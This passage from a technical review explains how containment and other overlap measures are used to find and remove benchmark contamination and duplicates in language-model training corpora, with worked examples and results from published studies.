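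This seems at odds with what Singh and colleagues found, which was that even n-grams occurring once mattered in the Llama corpus, though it is more than ten times as large. But their largest model had 65 billion parameters and may have been able to learn from a single copy in a trillion tokens. The corpus may also have contained other, slightly reworded copies, or some of the apparent advantage may have come from easier items. We can't tell from the two studies which explanation is right.

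When the copies appear in training also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, planting the texts in only one half or one quarter of the training. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter left no measurable trace in the finished model, because it forgot them once they stopped appearing. Texts that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same texts spread over the whole training. An overlap check normally ignores the order of the training documents, so it would give the same containment wherever in training the copies appeared.

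Models trained on planted copies of some test items generally did no better than ordinary models on the items with no copies, except for small improvements on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings. This supports using these clean items as a baseline. On WinoGrande, however, the contaminated models did worse on the clean items, which would lower the clean score and make the estimated gain too high.

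WinoGrande also shows that a close match can lower a score. Its sentences come in pairs that differ in only a few words but have opposite answers. Models trained on a planted copy of one sentence did worse on the other than on completely new items. An overlap check could still flag the other sentence as contaminated, because the two share most of their words.

The format of the copies also mattered. When models had seen WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions, their accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank versions fell as the number of copies increased. Models trained on reworded MMLU questions failed to answer the originals. A copy in another form may therefore add less to the score than an exact copy, at least for models of this size.

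### Removing the matches and retraining

Planting copies shows how much contamination can affect a score. To estimate the effect of copies already on the web, one can remove the matching documents and retrain the model. Jiang and colleagues did this with several n-gram rules, which removed from about 3% to more than 30% of the tokens in their corpus. Scores showed no consistent trend as more text was removed, and some models did about as well with over 30% of it gone. Many of the removed documents had probably matched only by chance.

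*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes a more careful version. The researchers removed the 0.13% of web documents that shared a run of 13 words with an item from any of twelve benchmarks, then used three methods to select a fifth of the remaining documents. They trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. The table gives the average accuracy on seven of the benchmarks before and after the removal. DSIR is an older method that selects documents whose words and word pairs resemble those of the benchmarks.

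| How the documents were selected | All documents | Matches removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.26% | 58.77% | +0.51 |
| DSIR | 59.42% | 59.88% | +0.46 |
| By similar word frequencies | 62.39% | 62.17% | −0.22 |

These changes are within normal variation between training runs. When the researchers repeated the training on the random selection with different starting values, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. Two single runs would have to differ by about 1.6 points for the difference to be distinguishable from this variation, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one.

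The model also had few chances to memorize the items. Each training set came from a fifth of the documents, so a question found in only one document had at most a 20% chance of being in the randomly selected set. The average also leaves out BoolQ and MMLU, two of the three benchmarks with the most matches. A larger model trained on the whole corpus could have gained more from the same copies.

After the removal, the documents with similar word frequencies still gave an advantage of 3.40 points over the random ones, compared with 4.13 points before (last row). A search of a million documents from each new selection found no remaining 13-word matches, so exact copies can't explain much of this advantage. Familiar vocabulary seems to help a model even when it has never seen the question. If this is also true of single items, those that share phrases with the corpus will tend to be easier, and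 part of their estimated gain will not come from copying.

Idahl and colleagues ran a smaller comparison to test whether contamination could explain the good results of models trained on their translated corpus. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the English source text, once with all the documents and once without the flagged ones. Throughout training, the two versions scored about the same on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA.

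This experiment had little chance of finding an effect. The check had flagged few documents, and most of those matched BoolQ, which was not among the five test benchmarks. Only 266 matches involved the two ARC benchmarks. The NVIDIA software that Idahl and colleagues used also ignores n-grams that are common in the corpus, so the most frequently copied questions could have stayed in both versions. The result shows only that removing these documents made no visible difference to a small model, although Idahl and colleagues say it rules out contamination in the source documents as an explanation for their gains.

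## Using containment to decide what to remove

Developers also use containment before training to decide what to discard. They may be merging two overlapping corpora, keeping a test set separate from the training text, or removing pages that quote a benchmark. A few benchmark questions left in the corpus can make the test results unreliable, whereas a few duplicate pages do little harm.

### Reading the overlap in both directions

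With two corpora, A and B, it is worth computing both the containment of A in B and the containment of B in A.

| A in B | B in A | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | The corpora are near-copies, so one is enough |
| high | low | A is mostly inside B, so only the rest of A is worth adding |
| low | high | B is mostly inside A |
| low | low | Keep both |

The containment of A in B and the containment of B in A have the same numerator, the number of shared n-grams, so they differ only because the corpora differ in size. If B has 25 times as many distinct n-grams as A, the containment of A in B is 25 times the containment of B in A. Both can be high only if the corpora are about the same size.

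To see what a merger would add, let |A| be the number of distinct n-grams in A and c the containment of A in B. Adding A to B then contributes

|A| × (1 − c)

new distinct n-grams. Suppose A has 2 billion, B has 50 billion, and c is 0.9. The corpora share 1.8 billion n-grams, so the merger adds 0.2 billion and makes B 0.4% larger. The containment of B in A is only 1.8/50, or 0.036, and the Jaccard similarity is about the same. Someone who looked only at these two low values would conclude that the corpora have little in common and might train on most of A twice.

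The formula counts new n-grams, which may not contain new content. If A were a copy of text in B with 5% of the words changed at random, its containment at n = 13 would be about 0.51. The merger would then add nearly a billion new n-grams but almost no new content. Two corpora can also have a large overlap when containment is low in both directions. If each has 50 billion n-grams and both containment values are 0.1, they share 5 billion. It makes sense to keep both corpora and remove the duplicate documents.

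### Why a single figure for a corpus is not enough

A corpus A can have high containment in a corpus B even if A's documents are not copies of documents in B. Suppose A consists of 2 million product pages from an online shop. Each page has 900 n-grams of menus and delivery terms that are the same on every page, and 100 n-grams that describe the product. B has one old page from the same shop. If we count every occurrence of an n-gram, A has 2 billion n-grams, and 1.8 billion of them are in B, so the containment is 0.9. Removing A because of this score would discard 2 million product descriptions that B lacks.

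Counting each distinct n-gram only once reduces the menus and terms to 900 n-grams out of A's total of about 200 million, so containment is practically zero. But distinct counts still mislead when the boilerplate varies, as in contracts assembled from thousands of standard clauses. And like a pooled figure for a benchmark, they can be the same whether nine in ten documents are complete copies, which one could safely drop, or every document is one-tenth new.

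Before dropping anything, one therefore has to find, for each document in A, the document in B that contains the largest share of its n-grams, and check which n-grams match. In the shop example, every page would score 0.9 because of the same 900 n-grams, a clear sign of a template. The remedy is to strip the template from all the pages and recompute containment. Even when the matches are real copies, dropping a document with 1,000 n-grams at a cut-off of 0.8 can discard up to 200 that occur nowhere else.

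Overlap between corpora is easy to overlook when each has already been deduplicated. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes that most developers deduplicate each source separately, which saves memory but can't remove text that two sources share. Its pipeline compared all sources together, using 64 processor cores and 1.4 TB of memory.

Merging corpora can bring back duplicates that earlier steps had removed. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes how this happens when developers extract text from the same web pages with two different programs. If pages 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, deduplication might drop page 1 from the first program's output and page 2 from the second's. The merged corpus then contains both pages. Deduplicating such merged corpora again cut the number of tokens by 7% to 8%, with mixed effects on benchmark scores.

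### Keeping a test set out of the training text

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from scanned newspapers and periodicals. Small language models trained on it have no information about later events. To measure how well these models predict unseen text, Kocur set aside 1% of the documents from each source. The measurement is valid only if the training documents don't contain the same text.

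Kocur first removed near-duplicates from the whole collection of 298,102 documents, using runs of five words and a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more. This removed 418 documents, which held 0.225% of the text. Kocur then drew the held-out documents at random and measured the containment of each in the training part, again with runs of five words. Of the 2,944 held-out documents, 51 had a containment of at least 0.9, and the highest containment was 0.998.

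These 51 were mostly second copies of newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued under neighboring numbers, or of books that two libraries had scanned. The newspaper copies had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the cut-off. For two texts of equal length, the containment is 2J/(1 + J), so a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 corresponds to a containment of 0.86. The containment reaches 0.9 if the copy in the training part is 10% longer, or if phrases from other documents fill in some of the gaps left by scanning errors.

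Kocur moved every held-out document with a containment of 0.5 or more to the training part and measured again, until none was left:

| Measurement | Highest containment |
|---|---|
| First | 0.998 |
| Second | 0.896 |
| Third | 0.495 |

The second round could still find documents at 0.5 or above because the documents moved in the first round had enlarged the training part. If two copies of a newspaper issue were both in the held-out set, and only one reached 0.5 at first, moving it would put nearly the whole text of the other into the training part. A single pass would have left such copies in the held-out set, so repeating the measurement was necessary.

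In all, 180 documents moved, or 6% of the held-out set, which left 2,764. Deduplication had removed only 0.14% of the documents in the collection. Since the held-out documents were a random sample, about 18,000 documents in the whole corpus would be at least half contained in the others at the same rate.

Moving documents wastes less text than deleting them, because the model can still train on them. The main drawback is that the held-out set is no longer a random sample. It now has fewer of the texts that libraries scanned twice or that newspapers reprinted, so a model's score on it measures performance on less repetitive text. The cut-off of 0.5 also leaves some overlap. Newspapers run the same notices and advertisements for weeks, which may explain why some remaining documents score nearly 0.5. Kocur also warns that the check can't match a modern transcription to an old scan of the same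 book, because their spelling differs and they share few 5-word runs.

A check can also show nothing needs to be removed. In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to write questions from textbook extracts and another copy to answer them. One experiment started from an Olmo 3 model whose fine-tuning data is public. If that data already included the extracts, or the 800 exam questions that guided the training, some of the improvement could have come from memorizing them.

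They compared about 2.15 million fine-tuning samples with the 12,260 extracts and the 800 questions. They looked for pairs whose estimated Jaccard similarity was at least 0.8, or in which the extract or question contained at least 80% of the sample's 13-grams. The second test was meant to catch short samples copied from a long extract, which Jaccard similarity would miss. They ran it with LSH Ensemble, the search method for containment among millions of sets. Neither test found a match.

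This is good evidence that no fine-tuning sample is mostly a copy of an extract. It is weaker evidence that no sample includes an exam question, because the containment test measures how much of the sample is in the question, not how much of the question is in the sample. Suppose a 500-word sample quotes a 100-word question and then solves it. All 88 of the question's 13-grams are in the sample, so the containment of the question in the sample is 1. But only 88 of the sample's 488 13-grams are in the question, so the containment of the sample in the question is 0.18. The Jaccard similarity is also 0.18, so the sample would pass both tests. Computing containment in the other direction as well would have caught it.

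Chen and colleagues also ran a looser scan with 5-grams and found two extracts from a chemistry textbook that shared 20% to 30% of their shingles with two fine-tuning prompts. They read the extracts and saw that the shared text was only the standard wording of voltammetry exercises, so they did not count the extracts as contaminated.

### Deduplicating with a containment rule

Most deduplication software looks for pairs of similar documents. *DataComp-LM* describes a different method, which compares each document with everything the program has read so far. The program stores 13-grams in a Bloom filter that starts out empty, and takes the documents one at a time:

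1. Split the document into paragraphs, and leave any paragraph of fewer than 13 tokens as it is.
2. For each longer paragraph, count how many of its 13-grams are already in the filter.
3. If more than 80% are, delete the paragraph. Otherwise keep it and add its new 13-grams to the filter.
4. At the end, delete the whole document if more than 80% of all its 13-grams were already in the filter.

This is a containment rule, with the paragraph or document as the first text and the corpus so far as the second. It differs from the usual definition only in that it counts a repeated n-gram every time it occurs. The Bloom filter's false positives hardly matter at a cut-off this high.

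Suppose a page has a copied paragraph of 60 tokens and a new one of 112 tokens. The copied paragraph has 48 13-grams, all in the filter, so the program deletes it. The new one has 100, none in the filter, so it stays. The share of the whole page's 13-grams that are in the filter is 48/148, or 0.32, so the program keeps the rest of the page. If the new paragraph had only 22 tokens, and so ten 13-grams, the share would be 48/58, or 0.83, and the program would delete the entire page, including the new paragraph.

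In that case, the program adds the new paragraph's 13-grams to the filter in step 3, before it deletes the page in step 4. If a later page contains the same paragraph, the program will treat it as a copy and delete it, although no copy remains in the corpus. This probably affects little text, but it makes the outcome depend on the order of the documents.

Unlike Jaccard similarity, the rule can cut a copied passage out of a long page and keep the rest. In a test with models of about 1 billion parameters, it removed 26% of the tokens, while a pipeline with three separate deduplication steps removed 41%. Both raised the average score on 22 tasks from 24.7 to 26.8, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

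The exact cut-off mattered little. Of 341 billion tokens, a cut-off of 75% left 203 billion and one of 99% left 218 billion, so most of the removed text was nearly or completely contained in earlier text. The minimum paragraph length mattered much more. When the program also checked paragraphs of 5 to 12 tokens, it deleted lines such as "1 stick of butter" from recipes. In one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the MMLU score was 32.5% with a minimum of 5 tokens and 44.3% with a minimum of 13. The two runs also differed in how the developers had divided up the corpus, so the minimum may not account for the whole difference. Deduplication that deletes short lines can damage useful text such as quiz questions and their answer options, which are often short.

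### When duplicates do little harm

Developers often save time by dividing a corpus into shards and deduplicating each one separately, but copies in different shards then survive. *DataComp-LM* compared one shard with 32, using the 5-token minimum. One shard would have yielded 1.3 trillion tokens from the whole web archive, and 32 would have yielded 3.9 trillion. Models trained on equal amounts of text scored 41.7 on the 22 tasks with one shard and 40.6 with 32. In another comparison, with a minimum of 20 tokens, the scores were 39.7 with 10 shards and 40.0 with 32. The remaining duplicates had no consistent effect on scores, and removing them in the first comparison would have reduced the text by two thirds.

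*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares DCLM-baseline, the finished corpus from this project, with a version that was deduplicated again. An epoch is one pass through the training text. The core score is the average over the same kind of task collection as above.

| Epochs | Core score, original | Core score, deduplicated again | MMLU, original | MMLU, deduplicated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
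| 1 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 58.3 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 58.6 | 57.9 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 |
| 10 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 | 51.4 |

The original did better in all but one of these comparisons. But the models trained on random samples much smaller than the corpus, and two copies of a document rarely appear in the same small sample. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much duplicates harm a model trained on the full corpus. It does suggest that the extra deduplication made the average document slightly worse.

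*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) found a similar effect when removing repeated lines across web crawls. The developers started with 20 trillion tokens from crawls that had each been deduplicated separately. They tried three rules for removing repeated lines, which dropped between 77.8% and 85% of the tokens, and all three produced worse models than the original data. Deleting every line that occurs elsewhere presumably leaves gaps in many good pages and favors odd text that nobody has copied.

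### Repetition as a sign of quality

If several teams have each filtered the web and kept the same page, the page may be better than average. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) uses this idea to select training text in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. The method combines several public corpora, groups near-duplicates with a Jaccard cut-off of 0.8, and keeps one document from each group. It also forms a smaller "matched" corpus from groups that span at least two of the source corpora. Building the matched corpus takes hardly any computation beyond the deduplication.

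The overlap was large. The Arabic corpora had 300.9 billion tokens after basic filtering and 177.8 billion after deduplication, of which 54.1 billion were in the matched corpus. To compare the results, Alrashed and Orabona trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect result.

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora, deduplicated | Matched corpus |
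|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

The matched corpus beat the best single corpus in every language. But the effect of matching alone, which is the difference between the last two columns, is clear only for Arabic. For Turkish it is 0.001, and for Hindi the matched corpus did slightly worse. Most of the gain in those two languages came from combining the corpora.

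Agreement between corpora is also weaker evidence if they aren't independent. The Arabic parts of C4 and CulturaX share over 9 billion tokens, which Alrashed and Orabona count as agreement between two teams. But CulturaX was partly a cleaned version of the multilingual C4, so the overlap shows only that the second team did not remove these pages. A page that appears in only one corpus can still be good. ArabicWeb24 was the best single Arabic corpus, although 93.8% of its documents survived deduplication against the others, compared with 56.0% for FineWeb-2.

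Those survival rates depend on the order of processing as well as on how much unique text each corpus adds, because the program keeps whichever copy it reads first. If two corpora were identical, the first would have a survival rate of 100% and the second would have a rate of 0%. Containment measured in both directions would show that they are the same, so it is a safer basis for choosing between corpora.

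*FineWeb2* (2025) goes further by putting some repetition back after deduplication. Deduplication alone helped in most of the languages its developers tested, but by very different amounts. They then repeated selected documents in the training text, taking into account how many copies each had before deduplication. This helped even in languages where deduplication had made little or no difference.

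A developer who deletes duplicates should record how many there were. Using those counts to select text risks benchmark contamination, though, because a quiz page that many sites have copied is likely to appear in several corpora, and a filter that favors repeated pages will tend to keep it. The contamination check should come after this filtering.

### What to do with benchmark text

Deduplication does not fully remove benchmark questions from a corpus, because it keeps one copy of each text. Wei and colleagues found in their planting experiment that a single copy can be enough to raise a score. Once a check has found copies, a developer can delete the documents that contain them, cut out only the matching passages, drop the affected items from the benchmark, or leave everything in place and publish the overlap.

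Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions occur in a corpus of a trillion words. Each of the 200 appears on 25 pages of 1,000 words each, and each copy is 50 words long.

| Action | Text lost | Questions left | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the pages | 5 million words | 1,000 | Copies that the check missed |
| Cut the passages | 250,000 words | 1,000 | Missed copies, and any answers or explanations next to the cuts |
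| Drop the items | none | 800 | Missed copies, and a score that is hard to compare with others |
| Only report the overlap | none | 1,000 | All the copies |

Deleting the pages loses twenty times as much text as cutting the passages, but that is still only 0.0005% of the corpus. For ordinary web pages, deletion is usually the better choice. Deleting a whole book or a large code file loses much more text, so it may make sense to split such documents first and delete only the affected part.

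The first two options are available only before training. Once the model has been trained, the developer can drop items, report the overlap, or pay for another training run.

**Deleting documents.** The K2 Team deleted every matching document, and *K2-Horizon* lists the removal rate for each part of the corpus. The highest rate was 0.026% of documents, in a set of worked answers to instructions, followed by 0.017% in synthetic texts that demonstrate ways of reasoning and planning. Of the 37 datasets with any match, 35 had a rate of 0.01% or less. If the 88,625 deleted documents averaged 2,500 tokens, they made up about 0.001% of the 22 trillion tokens. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. No documents matched the 2025 AIME problems or GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

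Other developers report similarly small losses. *FLUX* (2026) describes checking 62 million documents with Decon and removing 243, which overlapped with 517 benchmark items, 322 of them from MMLU. The developers checked the raw text, before parsing and filtering it. This reduces later processing, but checking the final text is safer because any markup left between words in the raw pages can hide a copy that becomes readable after cleaning.

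**Cutting passages.** *DataComp-LM* removed MMLU and HellaSwag matches from DCLM-baseline. It flagged pages that contained a question and at least one of its answer options, then deleted the matching questions and options. For MMLU, it searched only for the last sentence of each question, since some questions are long and their format differs from page to page. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the result scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% without the deletions, and 78.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 77.9%.

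The team concluded that copied questions probably did not explain the original model's good scores. The evidence is limited because the cuts removed only the last sentence of a long question, leaving the rest of it on the page along with any explanation of the answer. The search also produced many false matches, but these did little harm because a wrong cut removes only a sentence or two, whereas a wrong deletion removes a page. Cutting is therefore most useful when a check has to be lenient and will produce many false matches.

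**Dropping items** from the benchmark leaves the training text alone, but it can remove a much larger share of the benchmark than filtering would remove from the training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that NVIDIA's pipeline for post-training data, which teaches a finished base model to follow instructions and solve tasks, removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the total. These matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Dropping the questions instead would have removed a share of the benchmarks more than sixty times as large as the share of training data removed.

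The loss can be even greater for web text. Xu and colleagues labelled 27.7% of their MMLU sample as dirty in DCLM-baseline, so a developer who trained on that corpus would have to remove more than a quarter of the benchmark. A smaller benchmark gives less precise scores. In the example with 1,000 questions, a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points on the full benchmark and 1.6 on the remaining 800. Comparability is the bigger problem, because each developer would remove different questions and the remaining sets could differ in difficulty. Two models can be compared fairly only on questions that are clean for both.

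*DataComp-LM* left any benchmark text from the web in the 240-trillion-token collection from which it selected its corpus. It released software for finding that text and asked everyone who builds a training set from the collection to publish a contamination report. This suits a public collection, because its creators can't know which benchmarks people will use in the future. But every later user has to check for contamination, and a report doesn't undo the effect on a model that has already trained on the copies.

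### Sparing documents that match by accident

A false match does more harm when the filter deletes the whole document, so developers often add an exception or a second test. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of common 13-grams that are not meant to count as contamination. One example is "a true true b false false c true false d false true", which is what remains of a set of answer options after normalization. Without the exception, the filter could delete thousands of unrelated quizzes that have the same options from the training data.

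*MixtureVitae* removes boilerplate and exam instructions from the benchmark's n-grams before the search. It also removes every 13-gram that occurs in the benchmark's own training questions, which gets rid of wording that all the questions share. But if the training and test questions use the same reading passages, or if a question appears in both sets, the search ignores that text too, and the report will show no overlap for it.

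A second test can check n-gram matches before anything is removed. *MeditronFO* uses a shared 8-gram only to find candidates, then aligns the two texts token by token, which filters out incidental matches but still catches light paraphrases. This removed 18 of 24,061 synthetic patient cases. NVIDIA's pipeline uses a language model to check each candidate pair and removes a sample only if the model classifies the contamination as severe. Both methods are computationally practical because the n-gram search has already ruled out nearly all the pairs.

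If a training collection includes a known benchmark as one of its parts, removing the whole part is simpler and more reliable than searching for its questions one by one. *MeditronFO* removed all 434 rows of MedExpQA, a set of medical exam questions, before running its contamination check.

### Which benchmarks to clean for

Each additional benchmark means more deletions, and developers differ on which benchmarks to cover. The K2 Team scanned its data against all 208 benchmarks in its collection, but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. This makes the published scores less contaminated while deleting very little text, but anyone who trains on the released corpus and wants to use one of the other benchmarks has to do the removal again. Even for the 18, the counts in *K2-Horizon* are incomplete, because removal had not finished for two of the datasets, which had another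 12,616 matches in 8,462 documents.

Developers also have to decide which part of a benchmark to protect. For ARC and GSM8K, the K2 Team counted only matches with the test questions, because developers commonly train on the practice questions. The Olmo team removed matches with any part of a benchmark, because it had used some practice questions for testing to get larger samples. Either rule is reasonable if it fits how the developer computes scores.

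The stage of training also matters. *Olmo 3* explains that the team concentrated on midtraining, a shorter phase of more selected text after the main pretraining, and on the next phase, which teaches the model to handle long documents. The team chose these phases because of earlier evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found when they varied the timing of planted copies. A developer who can clean only part of the data should start with the last part the model will see. Copies in the earlier text may still have some effect, especially if there are many, so published overlap figures should state which stages the check covered.

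## What containment misses and what it wrongly flags

Deleting every document with a high containment score can still leave benchmark content in a corpus, because a text can reveal the answer to a benchmark item without sharing a long run of words with it. Containment can also be close to 1 for an item that nobody has copied. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) classifies contamination by how the leaked text differs from the benchmark, which helps predict where containment will fail.

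Some of their categories describe the benchmark as a whole. Selection means that only some of the items leaked, and distribution means that the leaked items are scattered among unrelated documents. Neither affects containment, which scores each item separately. Augmenting adds text to an item, such as extra answer options, and is not a problem either if the original wording stays intact. Containment is less reliable for masking, which removes part of an item, and noising, which changes its wording.

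### One word problem in seven versions

Suppose a benchmark asks: "A ferry carries 60 cars on its first crossing and 15 fewer on its second. Each car pays 8 euros. How much money does the ferry collect from both crossings?" The answer is 840 euros. The question has 30 words, so it has 26 5-grams and 23 8-grams. The table gives the question's containment in a corpus that has one version of the problem and no other matching text.

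| What the corpus contains | Answer | Containment, n = 5 | Containment, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question inside a long page of puzzles | 840 | 1 | 1 |
| The question with its three numbers written as words | 840 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| The question with 72, 20 and 6 as its numbers | 744 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| The same problem about a museum | 840 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| A paraphrase | 840 | 0 | 0 |
| A German translation | 840 | 0 | 0 |
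| Only the solution, (60 + 45) × 8 = 840 | 840 | 0 | 0 |

The museum version reads: "A museum admits 60 visitors in its first hour and 15 fewer in its second. Each visitor pays 8 euros. How much money does the museum collect from both hours?" The paraphrase reads: "Sixty vehicles board a ferry for the morning trip, and the return trip takes 15 fewer. If every vehicle is charged 8 euros, what are the total takings?" A reader would see at once that the two problems are the same.

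A cut-off of 0.8 catches only the first version. Lowering it far enough to catch the museum version would flag many unrelated word problems, because the museum version's few matches include common phrases like "how much money does the". No cut-off can separate the second version from the third, because they have the same containment even though the second reveals the benchmark's answer and the third has a different one. Converting number words to digits before the comparison would raise the second version's containment to 1 without changing the third's, but there is no similar rule for paraphrases.

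Program code has the same weakness. This function has 19 tokens if each name and symbol counts as one:

```
def add_up(items):
    total = 0
    for x in items:
        total += x
    return total
```

Renaming the three variables changes seven tokens and leaves no run of more than three unchanged tokens, so containment at n = 5 is 0 even though the program still does the same thing.

People disagree about whether the version with new numbers is contamination. Palavalli and colleagues define contamination as a leak that signals the correct answer to at least one test item. A problem whose answer is 744 doesn't signal the test item's answer, so they would probably call it prior task understanding, the skill a model gets from practising similar problems. NVIDIA's check of its post-training data has a category called method leakage for problems that differ only in surface details or numbers,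 and can remove them, though applying this rule strictly would delete a large share of the school worksheets on the web.

### Paraphrases and translations

According to the summary in *CleanScore* (2026), Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed in 2023 that rephrased or translated test items could get past n-gram decontamination, and that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on them matched far larger models. They trained on these items deliberately, so the result shows how much such items can raise a score, but not how often they enter training data by accident.

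*K2-Horizon* states that its scan will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items. Idahl and colleagues avoided part of this problem by checking their English documents before translating them into 36 languages. Checking after translation would have required a version of every benchmark in every language, in wording close to that of their translation system. Their approach would still miss an English exam that someone else had already translated into Chinese and posted on the web.

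### Semantic duplicates in an open corpus

A semantic duplicate is a training text that poses the same problem as a benchmark item in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its post-training data. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, and it equals 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

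For each benchmark item, the program picked the training texts with the highest cosine similarity, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates. The second step was necessary because even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were real duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, the set of short Python problems, had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each training dataset. Across all the datasets combined, 75.9% of the CodeForces contest problems had a duplicate among their 100 closest matches. Checking only the closest match would have found duplicates for 28.4% of them.

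In a sample of 190 pairs that people had labelled, the judge accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other, so the true duplicate rates are probably higher.

The definition is broad, however. A training text counts if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the benchmark's problem, even if the training problem is more general. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The duplicate found in the corpus uses recursion, while the benchmark's solution uses a stack. Programmers write such functions all the time, so they would be on the web even if MBPP had been kept private. This is not direct contamination under the test that Angulo and colleagues suggest. The figure of 100% therefore reflects how ordinary the MBPP problems are as much as it reflects leaks.

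Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| One shared 13-gram, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| One shared 50-character string, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| The Olmo 3 pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Jaccard similarity of 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
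| All the tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures probably somewhat understate how well n-gram methods work. The Olmo team had already removed matches from part of the data, so fewer of the copies these methods catch remained. Still, even all the methods combined missed about nine in ten of the CodeForces pairs and nearly all the MBPP pairs.

Some exact copies had survived too. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, was in the data for one of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stages, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

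### Why a clean subset may not help

The same researchers also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories, and tested it on both halves.

| Training text | Accuracy on the duplicated half | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | not given | 66.0% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% |
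| Similar texts that are not duplicates | not applicable | 68.6% |

Suppose a developer tests the model trained on exact copies and finds every copied item. The model scores 87.6% on the full benchmark and 87.3% on the clean items, so the developer estimates that contamination raised the score by 0.3 points. The actual rise was about 21 points. Comparing with clean items fails here because training on one half of the benchmark helps just as much with the other half.

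But the rise probably has other causes besides the duplicates. Each training example came with a worked solution by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and solutions by a better teacher model raised the scores further. The trained model may have learned how to approach such stories in general, which would help on both halves. The effect also varied by benchmark. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the other half of MBPP by 7.2 points but did little for ZebraLogic, where one combination of changes lowered accuracy by 8.5 points.

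In another experiment with fewer duplicates, the team trained three models on 10,000 examples each. Each model's examples included 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR problems, four for each problem in one half. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, the difference is partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

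Spiesberger and colleagues call four duplicates per 10,000 examples a natural rate, but they estimated it from MBPP and found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched. The experiment also duplicated half of the benchmark at once, so one training example in twenty was a MuSR problem. The experiment is good evidence that reworded items can raise a score, but weaker evidence that they have raised MuSR scores in practice.

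### Adding embeddings and a judge

The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, from October 2026, shows how a developer can keep containment and cover some of its gaps. It compares each post-training sample with the questions of 30 benchmarks in these steps:

1. Keep only the problem statement of the sample, and strip any template text that recurs across its dataset.
2. Compute the containment of each benchmark question in the sample, with 8-grams and 13-grams of words.
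3. Cut both texts into overlapping pieces of 512 bytes, and take the highest cosine similarity between any two pieces.
4. For each question, shortlist the 20 samples with the best combined score and the top two on each measure.
5. Send a pair to a judge, the language model Claude Opus 4.6, if its containment is at least 0.5 or its cosine similarity at least 0.75.
6. Remove the sample if the judge finds contamination and rates its severity at 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

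Cutting the texts into pieces matters because a single embedding of a long sample would mix the copied question with everything around it. This is also the reason to choose containment over Jaccard similarity.

To test the pipeline, NVIDIA altered the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways, each at four strengths, and mixed them with questions from similar benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, containment of at least 0.5 found 26.3% of the altered questions, cosine similarity of at least 0.85 found 61.2%, and the judge found 87.5%. None of the three methods flagged any of the 731 unrelated questions. The next table gives the share found by at least one method for some of the changes.

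| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Buried among other questions | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translated | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Cut down to its beginning | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Made more general | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words left out | 67.1% | 55.3% |

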